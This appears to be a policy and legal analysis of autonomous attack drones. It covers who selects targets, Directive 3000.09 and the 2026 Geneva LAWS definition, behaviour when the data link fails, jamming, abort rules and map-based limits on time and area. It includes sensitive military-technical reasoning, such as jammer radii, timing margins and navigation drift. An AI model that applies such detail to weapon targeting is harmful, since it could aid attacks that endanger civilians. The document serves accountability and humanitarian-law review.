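| Switchblade | after launch | one object in the live picture | the operator | that object, usually seconds before impact |
| Ukrainian last-mile FPV drone | after launch | one object in the live picture | the pilot | that object, usually seconds before impact |
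| Storm Shadow | after launch | one known target and its location | a mission planner | that target, hours or days before impact |
| Harpy | after launch | a class of radar and a search area | the weapon | possibly nothing of that radar |

The last two columns are worth keeping apart because a person can choose a target using old information. In a Storm Shadow strike, the choice of target is entirely a person's, but the planner's view of it may be far older than any FPV pilot's. An investigator who finds that a person chose the object still has to ask how much that person could have known about its surroundings at the time of impact.

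Searching for a known target can also turn into searching for a class without any change to the software. Suppose that other objects the software would accept as a match are scattered at random, with λ of them per square kilometre. The chance that at least one lies within a search area of A square kilometres is

P = 1 − e^(−λA)

If there is one similar truck for every 2 square kilometres, the chance that a search area contains a wrong one is about 5 per cent for 0.1 square kilometres and over 99 per cent for 10 square kilometres. A mission planner may have one truck in mind in both cases, but in the larger area the software will very probably have several to choose from. Some anti-ship missiles already fall between these two cases. The War Zone describes advanced models that can search for several types of ship held in a stored library and choose one by rules that people set before launch.

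### Why the particular object matters

Who picked the individual object matters because the attacker has a duty to verify the target. Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker has to gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether something of that kind is a lawful target, and confirm that the information and the decision apply to the object about to be hit. Sari calls the last task individuation. Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

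A Javelin gunner or an FPV pilot can complete all four tasks before handing over to the weapon. A Harpy operator can't, because at launch there is no particular radar to confirm. The operator can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set the required match, but the weapon gathers the information and confirms the target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts the decisive moment earlier, when a person activates the weapon. In the position paper that Sari criticises, the ICRC holds that judgments about whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The person activating the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make over its whole area and running time would be lawful. Sari replies that a person cannot verify an object that nobody has found yet. Taken literally, the ICRC's view would make every weapon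 that selects its own targets unlawful, but the ICRC proposes banning only unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and restricting the rest.

Sari is right that someone or something has to check the object after launch. But this doesn't show that software does the check well enough, and there is considerable doubt that it does in small attack drones. Sari sets out three options: the weapon can return the decision to a person, make the judgment itself, or break off the attack whenever it can't make the judgment. The first is impossible once the link is lost, and the second requires judgments about proportionality that current systems can't make. That leaves breaking off, which Sari concedes would make the weapon much less useful militarily, because it would have to do so even when the only expected civilian harm was damage to a car or house.

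### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, also classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself, and it expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the definition in full. A drone that selects a truck as its target is therefore autonomous under the directive even if a human is "on the loop", watching and able to abort the attack.

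A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that this includes "fire and forget" weapons, such as some guided missiles, which use autonomous functions to reach targets that a human has identified. The Javelin, the Switchblade and the last-mile drone all fit the definition. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and home in, so long as the operator decides which targets or groups to attack.

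A separate clause of the directive covers homing munitions that lock on after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the people using them rely on tactics and procedures to maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its field of view (its "acquisition basket") are the ones an operator selected. A Storm Shadow aimed at a bridge clearly meets this condition. A Harpy sent to look for radars that nobody has located does not, because no operator selected any of them.

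This clause makes the classification depend partly on how a unit uses the weapon. The same drone and software could be semi-autonomous over an otherwise empty field containing one known gun, and autonomous in effect over a busy road. The directive sets no minimum probability that the basket contains only the chosen target. A reviewer can't tell from the drone whether that probability was low, and has to check the mission plan for how large the search area was, how recent the information was, and what other traffic the planners expected.

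The current text dates from 25 January 2023. Sari (2026) cited this version in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* in August 2026, and Lundgren and Wood quoted it in November. The older wording still appears in, for instance, the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the Geneva talks, where an autonomous weapon works without intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text has only "an operator", but it defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't let software select targets on a person's behalf.

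According to the 2017 paper, the drafters of the definitions started from existing weapons and deliberately ignored how sophisticated the machine's reasoning was. Their concern was that people might rely on the weapon to select and engage targets. This is a sensible choice for attack drones. Under the directive, a crude program that dives at the first warm object is autonomous, while an expensive neural network that holds a pilot's lock through shadow and smoke is not.

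Lundgren and Wood object that definitions of this kind are too broad to be much use on their own. Read literally, they cover anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. They also notice that a weapon which "can" select targets seems to drop out of the definition when it breaks down, so they add the words "if properly functioning" to their own. The qualification also helps when a malfunction makes a weapon seem autonomous. If a last-mile drone's lock jumps from a tank to a passing van, nobody chose the van, but that doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon, and the investigator should ask how reliable the tracker is.

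### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

Governments have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026 their group of experts adopted a report by consensus. According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), paragraph 25 of the report describes a LAWS as one or more weapons that operate together with other technology and can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening.

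Almost every weapon that searches for targets by itself does so within limits that people set, so much of the argument was about what difference those limits make. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) stated that a weapon could still be a LAWS if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. Under that wording, a government could not argue that its drone was not autonomous because somebody had typed in "tank". The draft did not settle whether the drone would still be a LAWS if a person picked out several particular tanks together. On 31 August 2026 the chair proposed narrowing "group of targets" to a *specific* group, and Nigeria supported the change, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that three days later paragraph 25 was still unfinished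 and the chair asked delegations to leave it alone for the moment.

Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair read out the group's understanding of the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon can still be a LAWS if personnel set a category or class of targets and the system itself determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage.

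Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and the UN warns that it is not an official record. A lawyer who wants the exact wording would need the adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and the meeting recordings. The chair's meaning is still clear enough, and it matches the distinction Sari makes. The description covers a drone ordered to find trucks, even if someone carefully limited the search, but not a last-mile drone that its pilot has locked onto one truck.

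During the negotiations, one delegation, which the United Nations transcript does not name, objected to draft wording that mentioned the moment of engagement as well as the choice of target. It argued that the essential question was who determines the target, and that once personnel have done so, a human has already made the critical judgment. This view is right for drones that lose their link after lock-on. Requiring human involvement at the moment of engagement would have classified the Javelin missile as a LAWS.

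The chair's reading is less helpful for a drone with two modes, one in which the pilot picks the target and one in which the software does. The chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The drone is a LAWS by that test even when its pilot picks every target. But the exception for specific targets depends on what the personnel did in a given attack, so it would exclude the same drone when the pilot picks the target. The chair asked delegations to read the parts of the paragraph together, which does not resolve the conflict. An investigator can record both what the drone was able to do and which mode it was in, so that the findings do not depend on which test applies.

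The choice of target can also happen outside the attacking drone. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text requires only that components operate together. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this covers much looser networks, in which one device may detect a possible target, another validate it and a third attack, with the roles changing as circumstances do. Suppose a reconnaissance drone's software detects a truck and sends its picture and position to an attack drone. The attack drone flies to the one target it was sent, so its stored data could look the same as if a person had ordered the attack. To find out whether anybody chose that truck, an investigator would have to trace the message back to its origin.

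Lundgren and Wood consider the Geneva description too broad as well, because many weapons designed only to destroy equipment can also kill people, for example when debris from the target falls on houses. Governments have also been careful to limit what they agreed to. Türkiye stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and that the report's references to human control do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Paragraph 25 is therefore a good guide to where governments now draw the line, but which side a drone falls on does not determine whether an attack is lawful.

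### The three vehicles in the tree line

Some orders are hard to place on either side of that line. Suppose an operator watching live video sees three military trucks parked under trees and sends three drones with onboard recognition to attack "the three vehicles in that tree line". The link drops before any drone locks on, and a minute later a fourth vehicle pulls in beside the trucks.

The three trucks are a specific group by any reasonable reading, because the operator saw them and picked them out, much as in the chair's example of a formation. This holds even though the software will decide which drone hits which truck. The American Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition was designed long ago to work in a similar way. A missile would release the submunitions over a column of armour that people had selected, and each would find its own vehicle in the column. The directive's phrase "specific target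 groups" covers that arrangement.

Whether the drones might attack the fourth vehicle depends on what information the operator's order gave them. If they stored a separate picture and position for each of the three trucks, the fourth vehicle is in danger only if it resembles one of those trucks or parks where one of them stood. If they received only the class "vehicle" and the outline of the tree line, all four vehicles fit equally well. In that case, the software has only a class and an area, even though the operator chose three particular trucks. The chair said that this situation does not exclude a weapon from being a LAWS.

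Limiting the attack to three strikes would not solve the problem. If the software is equally likely to select any of the four vehicles and each drone takes a different one, the newcomer has a 75 per cent chance of being hit. If the drones select independently and may choose the same vehicle, the chance is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58 per cent.

The operator's decision about the three trucks doesn't cover the fourth vehicle, which was somewhere else at the time and which, in Sari's terms, nobody has individuated. One could argue that the vehicle joined the group by parking there, since a commander who orders an attack on a tank platoon would normally be pleased to hit a tank that arrives late. But that commander would be relying on the newcomer being a tank, and no person has seen the fourth vehicle.

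The drones might still count as semi-autonomous under the directive. The test in the clause on homing munitions is whether the unit's procedures maximised the probability that only the chosen targets would be in view. One unlucky arrival does not prove that they failed to, because that depends on how likely an arrival was. If vehicles pull into the tree line at random, once an hour on average, the chance of at least one arriving is under 2 per cent during a one-minute gap and about 15 per cent during a ten-minute gap. With one vehicle every five minutes on average, the figures rise to 18 and 86 per cent. A unit that accepted a ten-minute gap beside a busy track could hardly claim to have selected everything its drones were likely to find.

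The directive, in the text Paul Scharre annotated for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. With the link down, it can only stop. A drone that counts four vehicles instead of the expected three can stop on that basis, provided that somebody loaded the number three as a condition for attacking and not just as a maximum number of strikes.

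Those arrival rates also apply only if the new vehicle's arrival is unrelated to the attack. If the first drone hits a truck and the others arrive a few minutes later, the fourth vehicle may well be an ambulance that has come for the wounded. An investigator should therefore compare its arrival time with the time of the first explosion as well as the time the link was lost.

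## Deciding what the drone does when the link fails

If a drone loses its link before it has locked on to a target, it can't tell whether its operator wants the attack to go ahead or is trying to abort it. Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what the drone will do if the link fails. Under continue-by-default, the drone carries on with the attack unless it receives an abort command. Under stop-by-default, it breaks off unless it keeps receiving a signal from its operator.

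Continuing by default and stopping by default both produce mistakes. Suppose the link fails after the drone locks onto its target in 60 of 100 attacks, and the operators would have called off 3 of those 60 if they had been able to watch. Continuing by default lets those 3 attacks go ahead, while stopping by default cancels the 57 that the operators would have allowed. These numbers are invented, but a unit could estimate its own by counting how often its operators abort after lock when both links hold. If they abort one attack in a hundred over open fields and one in ten in villages, the same rule would be hard to justify in both places.

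The drone also has to detect that it has lost contact, but it can directly detect only the loss of the uplink. If the downlink alone fails, the drone keeps sending pictures that nobody receives, and no lost-link rule takes effect unless the ground station reports the problem. The operator then has to send the abort.

Radio links can drop out briefly, so designers normally set a waiting time before the drone treats a lost signal as a link failure. Suppose a drone is programmed to break off its attack when the link fails. If it is flying at 25 metres a second and loses its uplink 300 metres from the target, it would arrive 12 seconds later. With a waiting time of 2 seconds, it breaks off 250 metres from the target. With a waiting time of 15 seconds, it hits the target before the instruction to break off takes effect.

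### Six lost-link behaviours

Civil drones have used preset lost-link rules for years. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, lists hovering, returning home and landing as common responses. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators chose different procedures, which made drones less predictable for air traffic control. Attack drones have more options, and more can go wrong, because they carry explosives and may already be diving at a target when the link fails.

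| Behaviour | Human judgement it preserves | Military cost | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the attack on the locked object | A person's choice of that object | Almost none | People who arrive or surrender after the last human view; a lock that slips |
| Continue only if preset conditions hold | That choice, plus limits somebody thought of beforehand | Attacks lost to false alarms | Changes that no condition covers |
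| Circle or back off and wait for the link | The chance of a fresh decision | Battery, surprise, exposure to enemy fire | An armed drone overhead that still needs a rule for when its battery runs low |
| Return or land | The decision whether to attack, for another day | That attack, and perhaps the secrecy of the launch site | An armed drone coming down among friendly troops or civilians |
| Disarm or self-destruct | The decision not to attack without a person | The drone | Explosives on the ground, or a blast in the wrong place |
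| Search for a new target | At most a choice of target class and area | None, and possibly an extra hit | An attack on something nobody has looked at |

Manufacturers sell last-mile modules as a way for drones to finish an attack after the link fails. Wood and colleagues quote the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, which says its module "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost". The remaining danger grows with the time between a person's last view of the target and impact.

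Waiting achieves little if the drone stays where it lost the link. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2025, imagines a reconnaissance drone that switches to preset tasks when jamming cuts it off. It looks for listed equipment, then flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until it can report what it found. An attack drone could back off in the same way. If a jammer covers 300 metres around the target, a drone flying at 25 metres a second can leave that circle in about 12 seconds, and the operator can then look again. The drone will probably lose the link at the same place on its next approach, so the operator still won't see the final 300 metres. But the operator's last view will be about 12 seconds old at impact, instead of several minutes old.

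Not every drone has enough flight time for the detour. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), a datasheet for a large anti-tank munition in the same family as the original Switchblade, lists an endurance of more than 50 minutes and a loitering speed of 113 kilometres an hour. At that speed, flying to the munition's full range of 60 kilometres takes about 32 minutes and leaves roughly 18 for circling, which is far more than a small FPV drone has to spare.

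Returning home is the obvious choice for a survey drone. Topcon's manual for one describes a procedure in which a drone more than 20 metres up stops and flies back to its starting point at its current height. In a war, that flight could lead the enemy to the launch site. It also requires navigation, which jamming may have disrupted, and a drone that has used more than half its battery on the way out may not make it back. Operators can recover some loitering munitions after an abort, but others, such as the Israeli Delilah, which self-destructs, have no way to land.

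Disarming the drone can postpone the danger instead of removing it. If 1,000 drones abandon their attacks and the disarming mechanism fails in 5 per cent of them, 50 armed warheads land in fields and gardens. Even a disarmed warhead contains explosive that a farmer or child may find. Self-destruction in the air leaves less behind, but the fragments fall on whoever is below. Over a village street, self-destructing or swerving away might harm more people than hitting the target, so the rule should depend on where the drone is as well as when it lost contact.

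Searching for a new target is the only behaviour in the table that gives the drone more freedom after it loses contact with its operator than it had before. Beskrestnov describes jammed Russian drones that do this until they run out of fuel. No person has chosen the target that the software finds next, just as no person chose the fourth vehicle in the tree line.

One drone can follow several of these rules in turn. Before lock, it might back off to regain the link. After lock, it might finish the attack if preset conditions hold, and otherwise come down in an area that planners identified as empty. A reviewer should therefore ask about each stage of the flight separately. If the drones coordinate as a group, the reviewer should also ask about the links between them. Wood and colleagues identify the behaviour of an armed drone that loses contact with its swarm or the swarm's leader as a central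 concern. An operator's abort command could reach the leader but not the attacking drone.

The manufacturer, the unit or the operator may choose the rule. Topcon's manual requires the operator to choose deliberately among three procedures each time the drone is switched on, because different flights may need different ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This is true of the software's options, since an operator cannot select a retreat that nobody programmed. But if the software offers several options, a commander can still choose one for a village and another for an open field, and an investigator can ask who made the choice.

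### The jamming objection

The main argument against making drones stop by default is that it gives the enemy a cheap defence. If every drone breaks off its attack when it loses its link, a portable jammer can protect a tank without damaging any drones. If the jammer had a radius of 300 metres and drones waited 2 seconds before breaking off, no ordinary radio-controlled drone would get closer than 250 metres.

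Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that American systems will "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". He wants weapons that can perceive, decide and act without human supervision. Daniels, in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume they will have poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, predict that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose.

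The objection is convincing for an FPV drone diving at a tank, but it doesn't show that weapons must choose their own targets. An operator who locks onto the tank has approved the attack before the jammer takes effect, so no further approval is needed.

This suggests a middle course, in which the drone may finish attacking a target that a person chose but may not choose another. If the operator locks on to a tank from 500 metres away and the tank's jammer has a range of 300 metres, jamming no longer protects the tank, and the software never chooses a target. Jamming helps the enemy only if it cuts the link before the operator locks on.

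The middle course needs a rule for targets that disappear briefly. Suppose a truck drives behind some trees and the software finds a truck on the other side 3 seconds later. At 50 kilometres an hour, the first truck could have travelled about 42 metres. If there is only one truck within that distance, it is probably the same one. If there are two, or the gap lasts a minute, picking one amounts to selecting a new target, and the drone should break off. A manufacturer that advertises "reacquisition" after a lost lock should be able to state the time and distance its software allows.

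Jamming that starts at the front line is harder to deal with. The operator may never see a target to lock onto, and under the middle course the drone may not find one itself. It can still attack a fixed position that planners chose beforehand, or fly through the jammed area and try to regain contact. But supporters of the middle course should admit that an army that forbids its drones to select new targets will be unable to make some attacks on moving vehicles behind a wide band of jamming that a less restrained enemy could make.

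Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute in August 2026, replies to the objection by separating permission to attack from everything else a drone does. A jammed drone could lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. He argues that keeping full permission when the evidence gets worse "converts uncertainty into permission" rather than defeating the jamming. He would still keep some classes of target eligible for attack if several independent onboard sensors agree, which could allow more than the middle course does.

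Oktenli's more original point is about what happens when the link comes back. If one moment of good signal restores full permission, an enemy can switch a jammer on and off to influence when the weapon is allowed to attack. He would withdraw permission at once and restore it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, independent sensors have confirmed it or the operator has given fresh input. This is sensible, but the drone keeps flying while it waits. If the rule requires 5 seconds of steady signal, a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 125 metres in that time, so one that regains contact 100 metres from the target will reach it before permission is restored. Oktenli gives no trial results, and he expects the right recovery rule to differ between weapons.

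Armies can also make the link harder to break, at short range by using fibre-optic cable. For longer flights, AeroVironment's *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone* (2025) announces the munition's first launch from an MQ-9A, a large reconnaissance and attack drone, with satellite control and relay. The Block 2 datasheet advertises a resilient radio and a way to hand control to an operator further forward, which extends the range from 60 to more than 100 kilometres. Better links mean that fewer attacks depend on the lost-link rule, and they let the operator keep watching until later in the flight. But they are expensive, and a relay aircraft is itself a target. The drone still needs a lost-link rule because any link can fail.

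### What an onboard abort rule can check

An onboard abort rule can use anything the drone measures. It can stop the attack if the tracker loses the object, if the recognition score falls below a minimum or if a preset time runs out. The time limit is the simplest of these conditions because it doesn't depend on the camera.

Checks on the picture have to tolerate some bad frames. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second, the last 12 seconds contain 360 frames, and each frame has a 1 per cent chance of a score that is too low for no good reason. If these errors are independent, a rule that aborts on a single bad frame will stop the attack with probability

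1 − 0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.97

Almost every attack would fail if the drone aborted after a single bad frame. If the rule requires ten bad frames in a row, accidental aborts practically disappear, and the drone flies only about 8 metres further before it reacts. But real errors tend to occur together, for example when smoke drifts past, so the manufacturer has to find the right number by testing. A unit that finds its drones abort too often will be tempted to relax the rule, so a reviewer should check the setting in use as well as the one in the manual.

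Recognition becomes less accurate when the battlefield no longer resembles the pictures used in training, for instance after uniforms change (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The software may then give the wrong target a high confidence score, and an abort rule based on that score will not stop the attack.

Some designs also check for changes around the target. Miralles (2015), in *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, a patent assigned to AeroVironment, claims a drone that can leave its final approach when its own processing detects a change in the scene. In principle, this could help when somebody walks into view. But the drone could also react to a passing shadow, which may alter many pixels, and miss a soldier dropping his rifle, which alters very few.

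A drone following these rules therefore can't reliably tell whether people are surrendering or whether its target still has military value. A truck looks the same after its crew has unloaded the ammunition, and a house looks the same after the commander inside has left. An operator might learn of either change over the radio, but a drone without a link cannot.

The drones can't assess proportionality either, though a programmer could write a crude substitute, such as "abort if the camera detects a person within 30 metres of the vehicle". This rule would prevent some civilian deaths, but it would also stop attacks on vehicles with soldiers standing beside them, and the camera would miss a family behind a wall. The rule might be worth having for an isolated supply truck, provided that nobody presents it as an assessment of proportionality.

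### Wave-off features and what makers publish

Manufacturers of loitering munitions advertise a "wave-off", a command to break off an attack that has already begun. The munition climbs away and can usually attack again later. AeroVironment (2020) announced that Switchblade 600 operators could abort "at any time" if they saw non-combatants near the target, then use the munition against the same target or another.

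Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions from public material and found that manufacturers or others described more than half as having an abort or wave-off capability. They give the example of the Harop, an Israeli munition with a camera. The operator picks a target from the video, the Harop tracks it and dives, and the operator can abort the attack and try again with the same munition.

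"At any time" can't mean right up to impact, however, because any aircraft needs some distance to turn away. The Miralles patent claims a version in which the command arrives at least two seconds before the drone's closest approach to the target. At its advertised sprint speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the Switchblade 600 Block 2 flies about 100 metres in two seconds. The patent doesn't prove that the munition in service has this limit.

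The Harpy automatically aborts its attack if the target radar goes silent. This requires no operator input, so it works without a link. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang has the same feature, according to Bode and Watts, and both munitions return to circling after an abort. Because the abort depends only on the radar signal, it would not stop an attack if civilians arrived beside a radar that stayed on.

AeroVironment's datasheet for the Switchblade 600 Block 2 lists wave-off, recommit, onboard recognition of vehicles and the resilient radio. It does not cover whether the munition would finish the attack, circle, disarm or self-destruct if the link failed, either before or after the operator commits it to an attack. The drone manufacturer DeltaQuad has a public manual page, *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, for the setting that controls what a drone does when the link is lost.

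AeroVironment may have a good reason for not publishing the lost-link rule, because an enemy who knows it can plan around it. That justifies keeping the rule out of a brochure, but not withholding it from the commander who uses the weapon or the lawyer who reviews it. An investigator without access to the restricted manual should record the lost-link behaviour as unknown rather than infer it from the word "wave-off".

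Advertising is weak evidence of what a drone does when its link fails, even when it is more detailed. A 2021 United Nations panel report on Libya described the Turkish Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. Its manufacturer, STM, had earlier advertised autonomous and manual modes. After the report, STM stressed that an operator fully carries out the strike. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its wording rather than the technology. They also caution that public material can't show which functions soldiers use in combat.

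Testing can show more about how a drone behaves when its link fails than a manufacturer's brochure can. Oktenli proposes that testers deliberately interfere with the weapon and plot what its software permits over time, including whether a brief clean signal restores permission too early. For a drone with a wave-off feature, testers could cut the uplink before lock, just after lock and two seconds before impact, and record what the drone does each time.

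## Limiting time, area and target type in place of live control

A person who can't watch an attack can still decide beforehand where and when the drone may attack, what kinds of object it may attack and how often. If the drone enforces these engagement limits on board, they still apply when the link is lost. The limits matter little once a pilot has locked the drone onto one truck, because the pilot has already chosen the target. But if the drone searches for trucks by itself, they may be the only human decisions that still restrain it.

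Proposals to limit the time, area and target types of autonomous attacks predate the full-scale war in Ukraine. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the ICRC published jointly with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommended combining limits built into the weapon, measures that keep civilians out of the area, and supervision by someone who can intervene. They expected that an enemy could jam the link and prevent supervision, which would make the built-in limits more important. The ICRC (2022) asked governments to limit the target types, duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks. Before the Geneva session of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) again urged them to restrict these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature and to ban those that target people.

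### What each limit controls

Limits on time and area both reduce the number of things that can change before the drone attacks. A limit on target type helps only if civilians don't own similar objects. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) contrasts tanks, military radars and warships, which are military by nature, with utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Software that targets such trucks could easily attack fleeing civilians in similar ones.

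A one-way drone can attack only once, so a limit on the number of attacks has to cover all the drones that a unit sends into the same area. If the drones can't communicate with each other, the only dependable way to enforce a maximum of three attacks is to launch no more than three drones. The Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a comparable limit. As the ICRC notes, a weapon that releases explosive submunitions is exempt from the convention's ban only if it has fewer than ten, each designed to find and attack a single object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

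### How a boundary and a clock work without a link

Before launch, a planner marks the corners of an area on a map and loads their coordinates into the drone, along with a start and end time for attacks. During the flight, the software repeatedly estimates the drone's position and checks it and the time against these limits. It permits an attack only while the drone is inside the area and between those times, and it needs no signal from the operator to do any of this.

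Estimating the drone's position is the hard part of enforcing an area limit. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well as the operator's link, and the drone then has to calculate its position from its own measured movements (inertial navigation). Small errors in speed and direction add up. If the error grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown, a drone that has flown 5 kilometres may be 100 metres from its calculated position. To be sure of staying inside the permitted area, it therefore has to treat the outermost 100 metres as off limits.

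For a square area with sides of s kilometres, a drift rate r and a flown distance of d kilometres, the part that remains usable is

(s − 2rd)²

If drift is 2 per cent of the distance flown, a square of 2 square kilometres, with sides of about 1.41 kilometres, has roughly 1.5 square kilometres usable after a flight of 5 kilometres, less than 0.4 after 20 and none after about 35. A drone that circles for half an hour at 25 metres a second flies 45 kilometres, although circling cancels out some of its errors and a camera that matches the ground to a stored map can correct others.

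A reviewer should ask whether a manufacturer's drift figure is an average or a worst case. If it is an average, many flights will exceed it. The error from a single fault can also exceed any margin, as when rain on the camera sent the D4 off course for 20 minutes. An enemy who transmits false satellite signals could make a drone over a village calculate that it is over an open field.

The software also has to check the position of the target, because a drone inside the boundary can see and lock onto a vehicle outside it. Estimating the vehicle's position adds another error. If the drone's measured heading is wrong by 3 degrees, an object 1 kilometre away appears about 52 metres from its true position. Near a hospital, the margin must also allow for the reach of the explosion.

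Keeping time is much easier. A cheap quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than 2 seconds a day. But the planner has to decide whether the closing time is the deadline for locking onto a target or for hitting it. A drone that locks onto a target 2 kilometres away one minute before the closing time, and flies at 25 metres a second, will hit it 20 seconds after the closing time.

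### Michael Carey's map proposal

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, by Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, gives the fullest recent plan for using limits on time, area and target type. The Lieber Institute published it on 11 August 2026. Carey believes that, because of jamming and the pace of battle, approving each attack can no longer be the main safeguard. He wants commanders to use their judgement earlier, when they choose the drone's program and draw its map.

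Carey uses "program" to mean all the instructions a drone has before it attacks, including the classes of target, the rules for engaging them and the level of autonomy. He thinks a program alone isn't enough, because one flight may pass over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground. Rules strict enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused over the empty ground, and a commander can't change the rules during the flight if the link is down.

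Carey divides the operating area into cells. Commanders give each cell a risk classification, a maximum level of autonomy and a period during which these apply. Each type of drone has certified ratings that reflect confidence in its ability to carry out each program. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right rating may choose targets of a defined class by itself while the cell is open. In a cell with a hospital, the maximum is lower, and only a more highly rated drone may choose targets without a person's direct control.

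The drone changes its behaviour when it crosses a line or when the clock reaches a set time, without needing a message. When a cell's period of validity ends, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation. Carey would also bar a drone from operating autonomously in a cell if the drone's position is too uncertain for that cell.

The following invented example applies the plan to Carey's three kinds of ground.

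| Cell | What planners know | Valid | Ceiling on autonomy | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | about 40 residents remain | all day | a person approves each attack | battalion commander |
| Friendly platoon's position | own troops present | all day | no attacks | platoon commander |
| Fields behind the enemy line | no civilians seen in the latest pictures | 14:00 to 14:30 | the software may choose armoured vehicles if the drone has that rating | brigade commander |

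If the link fails over the village, nobody can approve an attack, so the ceiling there becomes a ban on attacks. If it fails over the fields at 14:10, the drone may keep attacking until 14:30 and must then stop. The unit still has to choose whether "most restrictive mode" means returning, landing or disarming.

Carey mainly wants to make somebody answerable. "Every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry," he writes. After a mistaken attack, investigators could ask whether the author classified the cell correctly, whether the drone deserved its rating, and whether the military need justified the designation. Carey would welcome software that drafts the maps, provided people make the final decisions on programs and cells.

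The ratings are the least developed part of the plan. Carey does not specify who would award them, how many levels there would be or what error rate each would permit. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that certifying a system before awarding a contract would help the military and Congress learn where it can be trusted and under what conditions it is most likely to fail. A drone that recognises tanks well on a clear summer afternoon may do much worse in snow, so a commander would learn little from a rating that did not include the weather, season and countermeasures of the test.

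Carey and the ICRC both want limits on place and time, but they disagree about civilians. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, while Carey would let a sufficiently well-rated drone choose targets in a cell that contains a hospital. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* is stricter than Carey about cities. Wherever fighters and civilians share the same streets, it would apply the existing "weapons hold" posture, under which a person authorises each engagement.

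### Kill boxes, no-fire areas and Aegis

Carey presents the map as an extension of what armies already do. His first example is the kill box, an area in which aircraft may attack ground targets without coordinating each strike with the commander who set it up. Planners in South Korea and West Germany drew the first ones in the late 1970s, according to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022). In the 1991 Gulf War, each box was about 30 nautical miles long and slightly less wide, and covered roughly 3,000 square kilometres. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners divided each of these into nine squares of about 340 square kilometres, according to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008). A planner could open or close a box as the situation changed.

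The comparison with kill boxes has an important weakness. A kill box frees a pilot from asking other friendly forces for permission, but the pilot still has to judge whether an object is a lawful target. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff stress in their doctrine that a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and they repeat the warning for free-fire areas, where any weapon may fire without further coordination. Carey's low-risk cells would go further by letting software choose the object to attack.

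No-fire areas are a much better precedent. They prohibit both attacks and the effects of attacks, with two exceptions. The headquarters that established the area can approve a specific mission, and troops under attack from inside it can respond with the minimum force they need. A drone without a link can't obtain that approval or reliably determine whether friendly troops are in danger, so planners would have to omit both exceptions. The remaining rule is simple enough for software to enforce because it requires only the positions of the drone and its target.

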